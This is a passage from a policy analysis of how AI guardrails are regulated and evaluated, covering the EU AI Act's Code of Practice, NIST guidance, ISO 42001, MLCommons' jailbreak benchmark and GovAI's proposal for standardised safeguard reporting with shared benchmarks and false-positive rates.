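Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act goes further than a voluntary benchmark by requiring companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks. Emmerson and colleagues point out that the Act describes the risks only loosely and doesn't specify which technical evaluations count as evidence about them.

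A voluntary Code of Practice fills in some of the detail. Companies may show compliance in other ways, and enforcement of the underlying rules is due to start in August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Signatories to the Safety and Security chapter (European Commission, 2025) recognise that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art" and that they should keep assessing whether their safeguards work. For guardrails, that wording is close to circular, because evaluators don't agree on the state of the art in testing them.

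The Code is more specific about who tests a model and how thoroughly. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), one appendix requires evaluators to draw out a model's abilities with methods that match the resources of likely misusers, for example by giving it tools or more computing time. Another appendix requires independent external evaluators. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on a personal wiki, reports that a company is exempt from this requirement if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Similar safety is judged partly on benchmark results, so a company may need comparable benchmarks to claim that exemption, but the Code doesn't specify which safeguard benchmarks are good enough.

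The chapter does not cover most guardrail buyers. It applies to models, not to the AI systems that other companies build with them, and the European Commission says it concerns only a small number of providers. For example, a bank that puts a commercial filter around its chatbot gets no test method from the chapter.

In the United States, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) was a non-binding second draft, released for public comment. In earlier comments to NIST, the digital-rights group CDT (2024) warned that a developer's risk assessments and guardrails may not carry over to applications that others build, and asked for guidance on communicating that uncertainty. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, covers how an organisation manages its AI but sets no test for filters. MLCommons comes closest to prescribing a method, since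 its jailbreak benchmark specifies how to score systems with and without attacks. But this industry benchmark is voluntary, and it grades a whole system, so a buyer can't use it to decide which guardrail to add.

### One standard or one way of reporting

A single standard may be the wrong goal. Artificial Analysis concludes that "there is no single best guardrail", because a creative-writing tool can tolerate a few misses better than constant refusals, while a service for children can't. The Institute expects developers to need different thresholds and different assumptions about who might attack them. A common pass mark would have to be too strict for some services or too lax for others, and companies would have a reason to improve whatever it measured and neglect everything else.

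GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposes standardised reporting without a universal pass mark. Companies would report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, together with false-positive rates on harmless prompts. They would also report how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how capable the model is once that happens. The adequacy of the safeguards would be judged separately for each major version of the service, since a company may offer the same model to vetted scientists with fewer restrictions. Requirements would rise as models became more useful for biology.

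This answers most of the objection. Operators who tolerate many false alarms and those who tolerate almost none can use the same two error rates without sharing a threshold. GovAI also suggests combining results into "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker. That would bring back a pass mark, though one tied to a particular deployment and threat. GovAI admits that current evaluations mostly cover the model and cover little of account checks or monitoring after release, so the levels would rest on incomplete evidence for now.

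Common reports can also mislead readers who don't know the reports' limits. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their dashboard. Twenty said they understood what a score meant, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The group was small, and because participants assessed themselves, their real understanding may have been worse.

Shared benchmarks also need shared labels. These are easier to agree on in biology, where companies largely accept that nobody should get help with making a pathogen. Companies agree much less about insults, political falsehoods or sexual fiction. A reporting rule for ordinary moderation would probably have to let each operator state its own policy and publish results for that policy, along with results on a common set of clear-cut cases so that readers could compare products on those cases.
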